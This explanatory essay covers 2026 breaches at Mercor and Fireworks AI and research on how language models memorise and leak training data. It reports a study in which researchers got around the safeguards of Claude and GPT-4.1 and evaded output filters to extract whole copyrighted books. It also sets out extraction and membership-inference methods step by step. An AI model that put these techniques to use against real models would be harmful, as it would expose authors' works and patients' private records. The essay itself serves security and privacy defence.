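The March 2026 breach at Mercor shows how ordinary password theft can endanger proprietary training data. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals to produce training data for AI developers. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) names Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among Mercor's clients.

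The attack on Mercor began when hackers compromised Trivy, a free security scanner. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to check their code before each release, and Mercor used LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI models from many companies.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how they think the attackers reached it from the scanner. Every step of LiteLLM's automated release process shared one computing environment, and the passwords for publishing new versions were stored there permanently. The developers had also not "pinned" Trivy to a specific version, so the process ran the compromised one. The scanner could then read the publishing passwords, although it did not need them.

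On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published the first of two tampered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The attackers bypassed the normal release process and left LiteLLM's main source code untouched, so customers who inspected that code would have found nothing wrong. One version ran its malicious code when a program loaded the library, and the other ran it whenever Python started. Both searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, encrypted what they found, and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

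Forty minutes was long enough to do a lot of damage because many companies' systems download software automatically. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* puts LiteLLM's downloads at nearly 95 million a month, which is almost 90,000 in an average 40 minutes, though some of those would be older, safe versions. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 organisations may have had credentials exposed.

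The attackers, a group known as TeamPCP, then had to find out which credentials still worked. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) cites an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that the group tested stolen keys with a freely available tool. Within 24 hours of confirming that a key worked, the group was listing the victim's databases, storage and servers. None of these steps involved an attack on an AI model.

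Mercor confirmed at the end of March that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. A Mercor spokesperson told Fortune that the company had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside specialists were investigating (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about what the thieves had taken.

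Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data. According to Hartman, the gang listed 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents such as passports. The gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples make it likely that Lapsus$ had some of Mercor's data, but they don't establish the total, which the gang had reason to exaggerate.

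Later accounts can make the total look better established than it is. The Next Web presents four terabytes as Mercor's own finding, then attributes the breakdown to court filings and the hackers. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reports that Lapsus$ claimed only hundreds of gigabytes. The evidence linking LiteLLM to the stolen files is also incomplete. Hartman mentions reports that the intruders used a stolen credential to enter Mercor's private network, but Nolan writes that it was unclear how Lapsus$ obtained the data.

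Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, The Next Web reports, citing Wired. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. Meta made no public statement, so the pause may have been a precaution rather than a response to a known loss. Still, the pause suggests Meta thought the data valuable enough to interrupt its work.

Lisa Gill, a Hawaii resident, filed the first class action on 1 April in a federal court in California, alleging that Mercor's poor security had put more than 40,000 people at risk of identity theft and fraud. The exposed records may include their names and Social Security numbers. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, reports at least seven such suits. It also mentions biometric data, screenshots of contractors' computers, and allegations that Mercor improperly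 collected and shared information apart from the breach.

Mercor seems to have recovered. By July it was in talks to raise money at a $20 billion valuation, twice the October figure, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026), although it lost Meta because of the breach, according to the article's headline. The contractors can't recover as easily, because they can't replace their faces or dates of birth.

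### Why labelling instructions are trade secrets

In US law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Expert-written training tasks fit this description well. A lawyer might write a task in which an AI model has to find the flaw in a commercial lease, along with a reference answer and a marking scheme. The developer pays for the lawyer's time, for someone to check the work, and for the tasks that turn out to be too easy. A rival with a copy could train on the finished set without paying for any of this.

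Labelling instructions can reveal even more. They tell contractors what counts as a good answer, which mistakes matter most and how to settle hard cases. A competitor could use them to work out which skills a developer is trying to improve and how it defines success. The Next Web reports concern that the breach exposed labelling protocols, data selection criteria and training strategies, and argues that a rival would find a method harder to replicate than a dataset. A leak of a few dozen pages of instructions could therefore matter more to Meta than a leak of a terabyte of interviews.

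These secrets are hard to protect because contractors have to read their instructions to do the work, whereas a developer can keep model weights from almost everyone. When rival developers use the same supplier, one break-in can expose secrets from all of them.

It is still uncertain whether this happened at Mercor. Nolan says the reports that customers' datasets and secret projects were compromised are unconfirmed. The breakdown from Lapsus$ doesn't list the datasets or projects separately, though they could be in the source code or the database.

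### The Fireworks AI breach

The evidence for the loss of customers' datasets is firmer at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains openly available models for other businesses. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) quotes the company's security bulletin on two intrusions. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October 2026, when someone was misusing its internal credentials. On 24 October, intruders used a breach at an outside cloud provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and gained access to billing records, datasets and other AI-related data. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds, from the same bulletin, that the affected data included incomplete models from a limited number of accounts.

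*Fireworks AI incident* (2026), a notice from one of the customers, the workplace software maker Notion, supports this account and shows how slowly the details emerged. According to the notice, Fireworks first reported a theft on 2 November, and the stolen data turned out to be synthetic test material. Notion disconnected its systems and deleted its data at Fireworks. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the intruders might also have accessed customer data, and two days later Notion learned that they had accessed transcripts of its users' conversations with Notion AI. Fewer than 1% of workspaces were affected, and most of the transcripts had no label linking them to a person or company.

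*Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) reports that intruders reached the driver's licence records of over 149,000 people. Uber had set up alerts, but none went off. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) summarises a driver's lawsuit, which repeats Uber's explanation that the credentials were valid and that Fireworks, its supplier, permitted those movements of data.

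Fireworks believes that the attackers belong to a criminal group that steals access to language models and resells it, leaving the victim with the bill. If so, they took customers' datasets while seeking access to models. This supports the security leaders' case, because a company can evidently lose training data to thieves who have no particular interest in it. It also makes the breach poor evidence of a criminal market for training data.

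### How much of this is training data?

Much of the data exposed in these cases was not training data. The security leaders' critics can fairly object that a pasted prompt, a driver's licence and a database password are business data that happened to pass through an AI company. An assessment of threats to training data shouldn't count such incidents just because reports of them mention AI.

| Case | What left, or may have left | Training data? |
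|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Source code and a meeting record | Not when staff pasted it, but the provider might train on it later |
| Vercel | Credentials and other stored settings | No sign of it |
| Mercor | Source code, a user database, interviews and identity documents (claimed); customers' datasets and methods (unconfirmed) | The customers' datasets would be, but most of the claimed volume probably is not |
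| Fireworks, some customers | Datasets and incomplete models | Probably |
| Fireworks, Notion | AI chat transcripts | Notion used them for classification |
| Fireworks, Uber | Driver's licence images and text | No sign of it |

Prompts can become training data. In 2023, OpenAI could train on conversations from the consumer version of ChatGPT unless the user opted out, so Samsung's code could have been used for training. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking consumer users whether it could train on their chats, which it would keep for up to five years if they agreed. Business contracts commonly rule out such training, which is one reason an unapproved personal account is riskier than an approved business account.

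Organisations can do the same thing to themselves. SC Media reports that in many recent breaches involving language models, the organisations had unknowingly trained on raw logs, exposed credentials or support transcripts. The hospital might save its assistant's conversations and use them for fine-tuning. A note that a doctor pasted into a prompt would then become a training example a few months later. Counting it only as a prompt would miss the longer-lasting problem.

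But this answer covers only some prompts, because a provider may filter out an eligible conversation or never select it for training. The objection holds for a company whose contract forbids training and whose supplier deletes each prompt at once, since what its staff leak is not training data, though they may still leak a great deal.

Suppliers provide a better answer, because someone who breaks into one can take the training data itself. The argument then doesn't depend on whether a prompt might later become training data. A company that trains other firms' models needs their datasets, and a company like Mercor creates training data. In the hospital's case, the contractor marking diagnoses has the letters before any model has learned from them.

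*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes a case that is harder to classify. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of coding-agent traces, which are step-by-step records of an AI system writing software. Developers can train coding models on such traces or keep them for testing or analysis. These traces contained working credentials, which someone used to tamper with another piece of software that Cursor distributed. The same files could therefore count as both proprietary training data and a source of stolen credentials.

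The objection is therefore sound against the broad claim that every leak of data through AI is a threat to training data. But it does not hold for organisations that fine-tune models, commission expert-written tasks or send datasets to a supplier, because an ordinary break-in can expose their whole training set. In the Fireworks case, intruders reached at least some customers' datasets.

### Controls

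If ordinary leaks come first, an organisation should start by finding out what data it has and who holds copies. The hospital's inventory would list the original letters, the training store, the contractor's copy, the search index, the logs and anything sent to a supplier, with an owner and a deletion date for each. If a supplier is breached, a customer with a complete list of what it has sent can prepare for the worst case without waiting for the supplier to finish investigating. This would have been useful in Notion's case, where the supplier's account of the stolen data changed within four days.

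The inventory should include credentials. In May 2026, LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. The company noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). In October, an attacker used the key to take control of LiteLLM's code repositories and publish another tampered version, which users downloaded about 49,000 times. This happened seven months after the Mercor attack, and LiteLLM had rebuilt its release process in between.

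Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. For LiteLLM, this meant running security scans in a separate environment from publishing and replacing permanent passwords with ones that soon expire. The hospital's assistant should search with the permissions of the doctor who is asking, not those of a service account that can see everything. It should be able to send data to outside addresses only if its work requires this.

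Retention limits reduce what a thief can find. Notion deleted its data at Fireworks on 4 November, too late to prevent the theft, because the intrusions had taken place in October. A rule that erased transcripts once Fireworks had classified them might have left much less to steal. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, reports that Fireworks by default keeps no data from its service for running models, and that the company found no evidence of leaked prompts or outputs there. But if the hospital erases its letters after fine-tuning, it can't easily retrain the model or check later whether someone poisoned the training data. Keeping one well-guarded copy and deleting the rest would be a reasonable compromise.

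Supplier checks have to go beyond a questionnaire at the start of the contract. David recommends restricting what each supplier's key can open and from which networks, sending as little data as possible, and practising how to cut a supplier off quickly. Uber's silent alerts suggest also watching for unusual volumes or times of access, even when the credentials are valid. Free software needs the same caution. The March attack did not affect customers who used LiteLLM's official packaged version, which had fixed the versions of its components. Dholakia and Jaff also plan to wait before adopting new releases, though waiting too long would delay security fixes.

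Some of these measures also protect against memorisation and poisoning, which gives security leaders another reason to put them first. A model can't memorise a name that the hospital removed before fine-tuning, and a store that few people can write to is harder to poison. But once the model has memorised a letter, changing the store's password doesn't remove that letter from the weights.

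## The case for ranking memorised training data first

Privacy researchers tend to worry more about the finished model, because it can disclose training data to anyone who can use it. Getting a letter from the hospital's store requires a password, but the right question may be enough to get the same letter from the fine-tuned assistant. The store's permissions apply only to its files and don't affect what the model has learned from them. A doctor with no right to open a psychiatric record could get a line of it in a draft about another patient, and the store's access logs wouldn't record the disclosure.

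This kind of leak is also hard to reverse, because deleting the original letter doesn't change the weights. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the letter, but that doesn't fix copies of the weights that the hospital has already given to another clinic.

The weight this argument deserves depends on how much training data models memorise and how easily outsiders can extract it. The evidence is strong for famous books but much weaker for private records.

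### Why models memorise

During training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. Through most of these adjustments, the model learns patterns that hold across many documents, such as that "discharged" often comes before "home". But when the same passage is repeated many times, each repetition makes its exact wording more probable, until the model can continue the passage from its first few words.

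Repetition is one of the strongest influences on memorisation. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) summarises earlier experiments showing that models regenerate duplicated passages much more often than unique ones, and that memorisation increases with the number of copies, the size of the model and the amount of preceding text in the prompt.

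Rare strings are vulnerable for a different reason. A model can often guess the end of a common phrase from its general knowledge of the language, but no general pattern predicts the digits of a phone number. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) explains that a model has to learn the exact sequence to reduce its errors on such unusual data. A patient's phone number may combine both risks, because it is rare in the language as a whole but could appear in every letter about that patient.

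### The extraction test

Researchers usually measure memorisation by trying to extract training text from a model, because nobody can read its weights like a document. The standard test takes 100 consecutive tokens from the training data. The first 50, called the prefix, serve as the prompt, and the other 50 (about 37 words) are the target. If the model continues the prefix with the target, the passage counts as extracted.

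In most early versions of the test, the model got one pass-or-fail try at each passage and picked the most probable token at every step, a method called greedy decoding. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, showed that this method misses a good deal of memorisation. In one of their examples, greedy decoding matched the target for 36 tokens, then diverged from it because the correct next token was only the second most probable. When the model chose its tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, as many chatbots do, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole target.

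The probability of the target, p, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each term is the probability of one target token, given the prefix and the target tokens before it. With fifty terms, small differences compound: p is about 61% if every token has a probability of 99%, but about 0.5% if every token has a probability of 90%.

A user can also try more than once. The chance of missing the target in a single try is 1 − p, and the chance of missing it in n independent tries is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

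1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each try has a 1% chance of producing a given letter from the hospital. A tester who tried once would probably record the letter as safe. The chance of having seen it rises to 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 299, which a simple program could make in minutes.

The attacker would still have to pick the real text out of 299 outputs, which is hard when the text is a letter full of plausible medical detail. But Hayes and colleagues point out that people can check many kinds of sensitive data independently. An attacker can ring a phone number, for example, to find out whether it is real.

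Because the hospital has full access to the model, it can calculate p for a letter in one pass, without generating any samples. It could do this for every letter before putting the assistant into use. It would then have to decide how high a value to accept. Hayes and colleagues deliberately recommend no figure, because a stock phrase and a credit card number call for different limits.

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, was the first paper on the subject and introduced the method. Many of their early hits were false alarms, such as a model counting from 1 to 100, which they screened out by checking whether a smaller model gave the text an equally high probability. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues carried out the first large extraction attack on a commercial system, ChatGPT, and recovered one exact passage of just over 4,000 characters.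 Both papers are now mainly of historical interest, because later experiments have recovered far more.

### Whole books from commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models with safeguards in place: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They ran the tests in August and September 2025, using thirteen books. Eleven were still in copyright in the United States, including *1984*, *Beloved* and *The Hunger Games*. The other two were *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*.

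The team gave each model only the opening words of a book, then repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini and Grok complied from the start, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the team bypassed their safeguards.

The team scored the output by near-verbatim recall, the share of a book that the model reproduces in order and in long passages. Their software finds runs of words that are identical in the book and the output, and joins runs separated by only a few differing words. It then discards any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. Recall is the number of matching words that remain, divided by the length of the book. A retelling of the plot in new words scores zero, as happened when GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters and events but in its own sentences.

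The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other runs recovered 10% of the book or less, and none of the four models continued *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel, accurately enough for the team to proceed. But even a small share of a long book can be a lot of text. Grok reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which came to about 3,700 words.

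A run with Claude often cost more than $100, far more than the price of a novel. Someone seeking unpublished source code might still pay that much, and runs with Gemini typically cost less than a dollar.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the models. They adjusted the settings separately for each model and mostly report the single run that recovered the most text. GPT-4.1 scored low because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, and the team recovered more when they tested it chapter by chapter. The results are therefore a lower limit on what the models had memorised of these books. They are a poor guide to books in general, because the team mostly chose titles that an earlier study found Llama 3.1 70B, another model, had heavily memorised.

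### Near-verbatim copies

A test for exact matches misses a copy with one misplaced comma. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, count a continuation as a near-verbatim copy if inserting, deleting or replacing at most five tokens would turn it into the 50-token target. The risk for a passage is the combined probability of all its near-verbatim copies. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of producing the exact words and at least a 72% chance of producing a near-verbatim copy.

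Replacing just two tokens in a target can give more than a trillion variants, far too many to check. Generating samples and counting the near copies is also slow, since a reliable estimate for a low-risk passage can take about 100,000 samples. The team's method instead builds continuations one token at a time, keeps only the 20 most probable versions at each step, and then adds up the probabilities of the near copies it has found. This total may leave some out but can't exceed the true risk, and finding it takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

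The team applied this to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the publicly available training data of OLMo 2 32B. They counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a copy. The usual test, greedy decoding with exact matching, found 0.61% of the passages, while the new method found 2.57%, so the usual test had missed more than three-quarters of them. The number of extractable passages also rose with model size. For *The Great Gatsby*, it went from 240 in the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 to 4,324 in the 70-billion-weight version.

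Near copies matter more for some private data than for others. A discharge letter with a changed comma reveals as much as the original, but a phone number with one wrong digit may belong to somebody else.

### Text the model never saw

A model can also complete text that was never in its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples in which a model continues a list of December dates, or the alphabet from K onwards. A correct completion therefore doesn't prove memorisation, and some of the successes in the experiments described so far might have been good guesses.

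Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, accept that a match alone proves little. They argue that a claim of memorisation needs a baseline from similar text that the model can't have seen. To illustrate this with a deliberately absurd test, they gave a version of OLMo 2 32B Wikipedia passages in the prompt and asked it to repeat them word for word. It succeeded with 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages written later. A tester who tried only the first group could have claimed that the model leaked 70% of its training data, when it was only copying from the prompt.

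The same problem can affect serious methods. One earlier approach treats a quotation as memorised if a computer search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that a slightly modified version of this approach worked on a famous line by hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark that basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

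Their solution is to set the threshold for p using unseen text. On Wikipedia, the calibration went as follows:

1. The team took 5,000 passages from articles dated between January 2021 and December 2023, which were in OLMo 2's training data, and 5,000 from articles dated 2024, which came too late to be included.
2. They calculated p for all 10,000 targets, using the same method throughout.
3. They chose an acceptable rate of false positives, such as 0.1%. Multiplying this by 5,001 and rounding down gives 5, so the threshold was the fifth-highest p among the unseen passages.
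4. They counted a training passage as memorised only if its p was above that threshold.

This works because a new unseen passage is equally likely to take any place when ranked with the other 5,000. Its chance of landing in the top five is 5 in 5,001, or just under 0.1%. The guarantee holds only if the two sets of passages are alike except in whether the model trained on them. The test can support a claim of memorisation but cannot rule it out, so a passage below the threshold may still be memorised.

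The results depended heavily on the length of the target. With targets of 10 tokens, the threshold was 0.95, so the model had to be almost certain of the text before the team could call it memorised. With 50 tokens, the threshold was about 0.000009. Target length also affected the results of greedy decoding. At 10 tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate was 1.84%, so predictable text could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. At 50 tokens, the model completed 0.74%, with a false-positive rate of 0.04%, and even that 0.04% came from a passage whose text turned out to be in the training data.

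For individual books, the team used a later book by the same author as the baseline. They compared *The Hunger Games* with Suzanne Collins's 2025 novel *Sunrise on the Reaping*, after removing its quotations from Edgar Allan Poe. They used the highest p in the later book as the threshold for the earlier one. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost none of the thriller *Killer Instinct*, but 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*.

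Most of that text would never reach a user. The thresholds for the books were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. At a probability of 10⁻²¹ per try, a 95% chance of seeing the target would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries a second. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore reserve "extractable memorization" for text that passes the calibrated test and that someone could realistically obtain. Within 100,000 tries, this was 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* for exact copies and 18.7% for near copies. Rankings of disclosure threats should use these figures, though the larger figure is relevant to whether a model contains its training data.

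### Which earlier claims survive

The results from commercial models hold up well. Ahmed and colleagues counted only passages with at least 100 matching words. They also tested a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none of the models could continue it. One novel is a weaker control than a matched book for each title, but coincidence is a very poor explanation for a model reproducing thousands of words of *Harry Potter* in order.

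The near-verbatim results also hold. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues ran their method on 5,000 unseen Wikipedia passages and found almost nothing. Their cut-off of one in a thousand was more than 100 times the threshold the later calibration produced for exact copies from the same model.

The definitions in the two historical papers are flawed because, as Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues show, both would count a model simply repeating its prompt as memorisation. Nasr and colleagues' evidence is stronger than their definition, because they required exact matches of at least 50 tokens with text that was probably in the training data, and false positives are rare at that length.

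Claims of memorisation are weakest when they rest on short matches. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu and colleagues reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts any run of five or more matching words, pooled from 100 outputs for each excerpt. The prompts were detailed plot summaries of the excerpts, so a model could have assembled some matches from words in the prompt. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

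Liu and colleagues did not run their procedure on books too recent for the models to have seen, so nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is genuine extraction. Cooper does accept their longest passages, one of which ran to around 460 words, as genuine.

The opposite claim, that extraction is unreliable evidence because models complete unseen text, also fails. According to Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, the studies behind it did not remove near-duplicates of the supposedly unseen passages from the training data, so some of those passages may not have been unseen. A calibrated test accounts for the alphabet and the December dates, because equally predictable passages in the baseline would raise the threshold.

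A. Feder Cooper co-authored the calibrated test, the critique of Liu and colleagues, and both of the 2026 studies that hold up best. This overlap doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but it would be reassuring if another group applied the test to the same models.

The hospital could apply the method more easily than the researchers did, because it can set aside some of its own letters before fine-tuning, while they had to search for new books and articles that resembled the old ones. It would need at least 999 unseen letters to support a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It should set aside all of a patient's letters together, so that details from the unseen letters don't also appear in the training set.

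### From famous books to private records

*Harry Potter* is close to a worst case for memorisation, because so many copies and quotations are online. Much of the other text that models memorise is not worth stealing. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) looked for memorised documents in a small version of OLMo 2 and found many software licences and other boilerplate. The hospital's letters are likely to be full of standard phrases too, and a test that counted these would exaggerate the danger to patients.

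A private detail may appear in the training data only once or a few times. Noor and colleagues tested how repetition affects memorisation by fine-tuning four small models, each with one or two billion weights. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to the training data, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that had preceded each address or number and checked whether the model supplied it.

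The rate of extraction rose steeply with repetition, but at very different points for different models:

- Gemma 2 2B revealed 46.9% of the details that had appeared 5 times and 88.1% of those that had appeared 10 times.
- Llama 3.2 1B revealed 16.4% at 5 times, 64.4% at 10 and 94.7% at 20.
- Gemma 3 1B revealed almost nothing up to 10 times, then 7.7% at 20 and 61.7% at 50.
- VaultGemma 1B revealed 6.3% at 20 times and 45.8% at 50, although its developers had used differential privacy in its original training.

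The last result matters to anyone who fine-tunes a supplier's model, because the supplier's privacy guarantee covers only the supplier's data.

Each group contained different addresses and numbers, so some groups might have been easier to memorise than others. To check, the team trained Gemma 2 2B repeatedly on the same 50 details. The model reproduced none of them when they appeared once in the training data, 36% when they appeared 5 times and 98% when they appeared 50 times. The details are much shorter than 50 tokens, so lucky guesses are again possible, but a model that was guessing should also have got some of them right when they appeared only once.

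The experiment made extraction easier than it might be in practice. The attacker knew the exact text before each detail and used the same form of request as in training, and the models' other training tasks included picking personal details out of text. Training also made three passes through the data, so even a detail that "appeared once" was used three times.

Other features suggest that the tests may understate the risk. Commercial models are much larger, and larger models generally memorise more. The main test allowed one try per detail and a second test allowed ten, far fewer than the 299 in the earlier example. Zero out of 50 is also compatible with a true rate of a few per cent, which could mean hundreds of patients at a large hospital.

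For the hospital, this suggests that the patients at greatest risk are those with the most letters. A patient who came in once for a broken wrist is probably fairly safe from extraction. Someone who has had kidney dialysis for ten years might have 120 letters, all repeating the same address, phone number and diagnosis. The risk to the rare-disease patient from the earlier example may fall anywhere between these two, depending on how often the hospital wrote about them.

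The case for ranking memorisation first is strongest when a company lets the public query a model trained on valuable text that appears repeatedly in the training data. It is weaker for an assistant that only doctors can use, particularly if they already have access to most of the records it was trained on. Extraction also tends to yield only one passage or detail at a time, and the attacker often needs to know some of the surrounding text. These results all come from researchers' experiments, which show that models can leak training data but provide little evidence of how often anyone exploits this.

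### Deduplication and output filters

Since repetition is a main cause of memorisation, an obvious remedy is deduplication, or removing repeated passages before training. It works best on exact copies. Finding a second edition of a novel, or a discharge letter that a doctor reissued with one changed dose, takes software that also recognises near-duplicates.

Even good deduplication would do little to protect the dialysis patient. The 120 letters describe different appointments, so none is a copy of another, yet the phone number appears in all of them. The hospital would have to remove the number from the letters. Removing such details helps, but *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* cites work in which attackers reconstructed redacted details from their context with high accuracy. The hospital also can't deduplicate the data that its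 supplier used to train the original model.

Changes to training can reduce the remaining risk. Noor and colleagues tried gradient clipping, which limits how far any one example can shift the weights at each step. For Llama 3.2 1B, this cut extraction at 10 repetitions from 64.4% to almost zero, but at 50 repetitions every detail was still extracted. For Gemma 3 1B, extraction at 50 repetitions rose from 61.7% to 83.3%. Only differential privacy stopped all 9,600 attempts, and it made the models worse at their other tasks.

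Once the model is in use, its operator can limit how many requests each person makes, which the formula shows is worth doing when p is small. A limit of 100 requests a day delays a determined user by only three days at p = 0.01, but by more than 80 years at p = 0.000001, because the user would then need about three million tries.

An output filter compares each answer with a collection of protected text and blocks any match before the user sees it. If the filter looks only for exact matches, it lets near copies through. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found 1,289 passages of *The Great Gatsby* that the largest Llama 2 model had no chance of reproducing exactly under their settings, but at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproducing almost exactly. A looser filter would catch more near copies, but it might also stop the hospital's assistant from giving standard instructions about a drug,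 because the same instructions appear in hundreds of old letters.

The filters on commercial models had mixed results in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues. Gemini sometimes returned an empty answer with a link to a notice about reciting copyrighted material, but the team still recovered most of *Harry Potter* from it. Claude and Grok often answered more than a hundred requests in a row without triggering a filter, while GPT-4.1 always eventually refused to continue.

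The filter has to compare the assistant's answers with the private records, so the hospital would have to keep its letters, or a searchable index of them, connected to the assistant for as long as it was in use. That conflicts with the advice to delete spare copies and gives intruders another target. The filter also protects only the hospital's own service, because anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without it.

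## Inferring who or what was in the training data

An output filter can stop a model from repeating a patient's letter, but people can also learn about training data from answers that don't quote it. They might examine the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, or ask a question whose answer depends on what the model learned about one person.

The harm from membership inference depends on what the people in the training data have in common. Suppose the hospital trains a second model using only letters from its HIV clinic. An insurer has an old letter about an applicant that lists allergies and blood pressure but no diagnosis. The family doctor who wrote it sent a copy to every clinic treating the applicant. If the insurer can show that the clinic's model was trained on this letter, it learns that the applicant is a patient there and so probably has HIV, even though the model hasn't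 reproduced any of the letter. The same test on the discharge-letter assistant would reveal only that the applicant had once been a patient of the hospital.

### Comparing models trained with and without a record

The simplest test for whether a text was in the training data uses the model's loss on that text, a number that is low when the model assigns the text a high probability. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so a low loss suggests that the text may have been among them. But a text made up of stock phrases has a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it.

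Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, dealt with this by judging each record against its own baseline. Their likelihood-ratio attack would work like this on the insurer's letter:

1. The attacker collects similar letters and trains many comparison models on random selections of them, adding the insurer's letter to half of the selections.
2. The attacker measures each comparison model's loss on the insurer's letter. This gives two sets of losses, one from models that trained on the letter and one from models that didn't.
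3. The attacker fits a bell curve to each set.
4. The attacker measures the clinic model's loss on the letter and divides the height of the "with" curve at that value by the height of the "without" curve.
5. If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the letter was in the training data.

For example, the losses might average 2.0 with the letter and 2.4 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. If the clinic's model has a loss of 1.9, that loss is about 20 times as likely if the model trained on the letter as if it didn't. Carlini and colleagues rescale the model's confidence before fitting the curves, because raw losses don't follow a bell curve.

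They trained 256 comparison models for most of their tests. That is feasible for a small image classifier, which took them six minutes to train, but not for a large commercial language model.

### False positives and base rates

An attack's average accuracy can hide how dangerous it is. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks with the same average accuracy. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. At a hospital with 100,000 patients, the first would expose 100 people for certain and the second would expose none.

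Researchers therefore report an attack's true-positive rate, the share of members it flags, at a low false-positive rate, the share of non-members it flags by mistake. Against a classifier of small photographs, the simple loss test was right about 60% of the time on average. But when Carlini and colleagues took the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which the test rates as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the likelihood-ratio attack identified 8.4% of the members and the loss test identified none.

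Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if members are rare. Suppose an attack has a true-positive rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 1 candidate in 1,000 is a member. Among a million candidates there are 1,000 members, of whom the attack flags 10, and 999,000 non-members, of whom it flags 999. Only 10 of the 1,009 flagged records are members, or about 1%. With π for the share of candidates who are members, the general formula is:

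chance that a flagged record is a member = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

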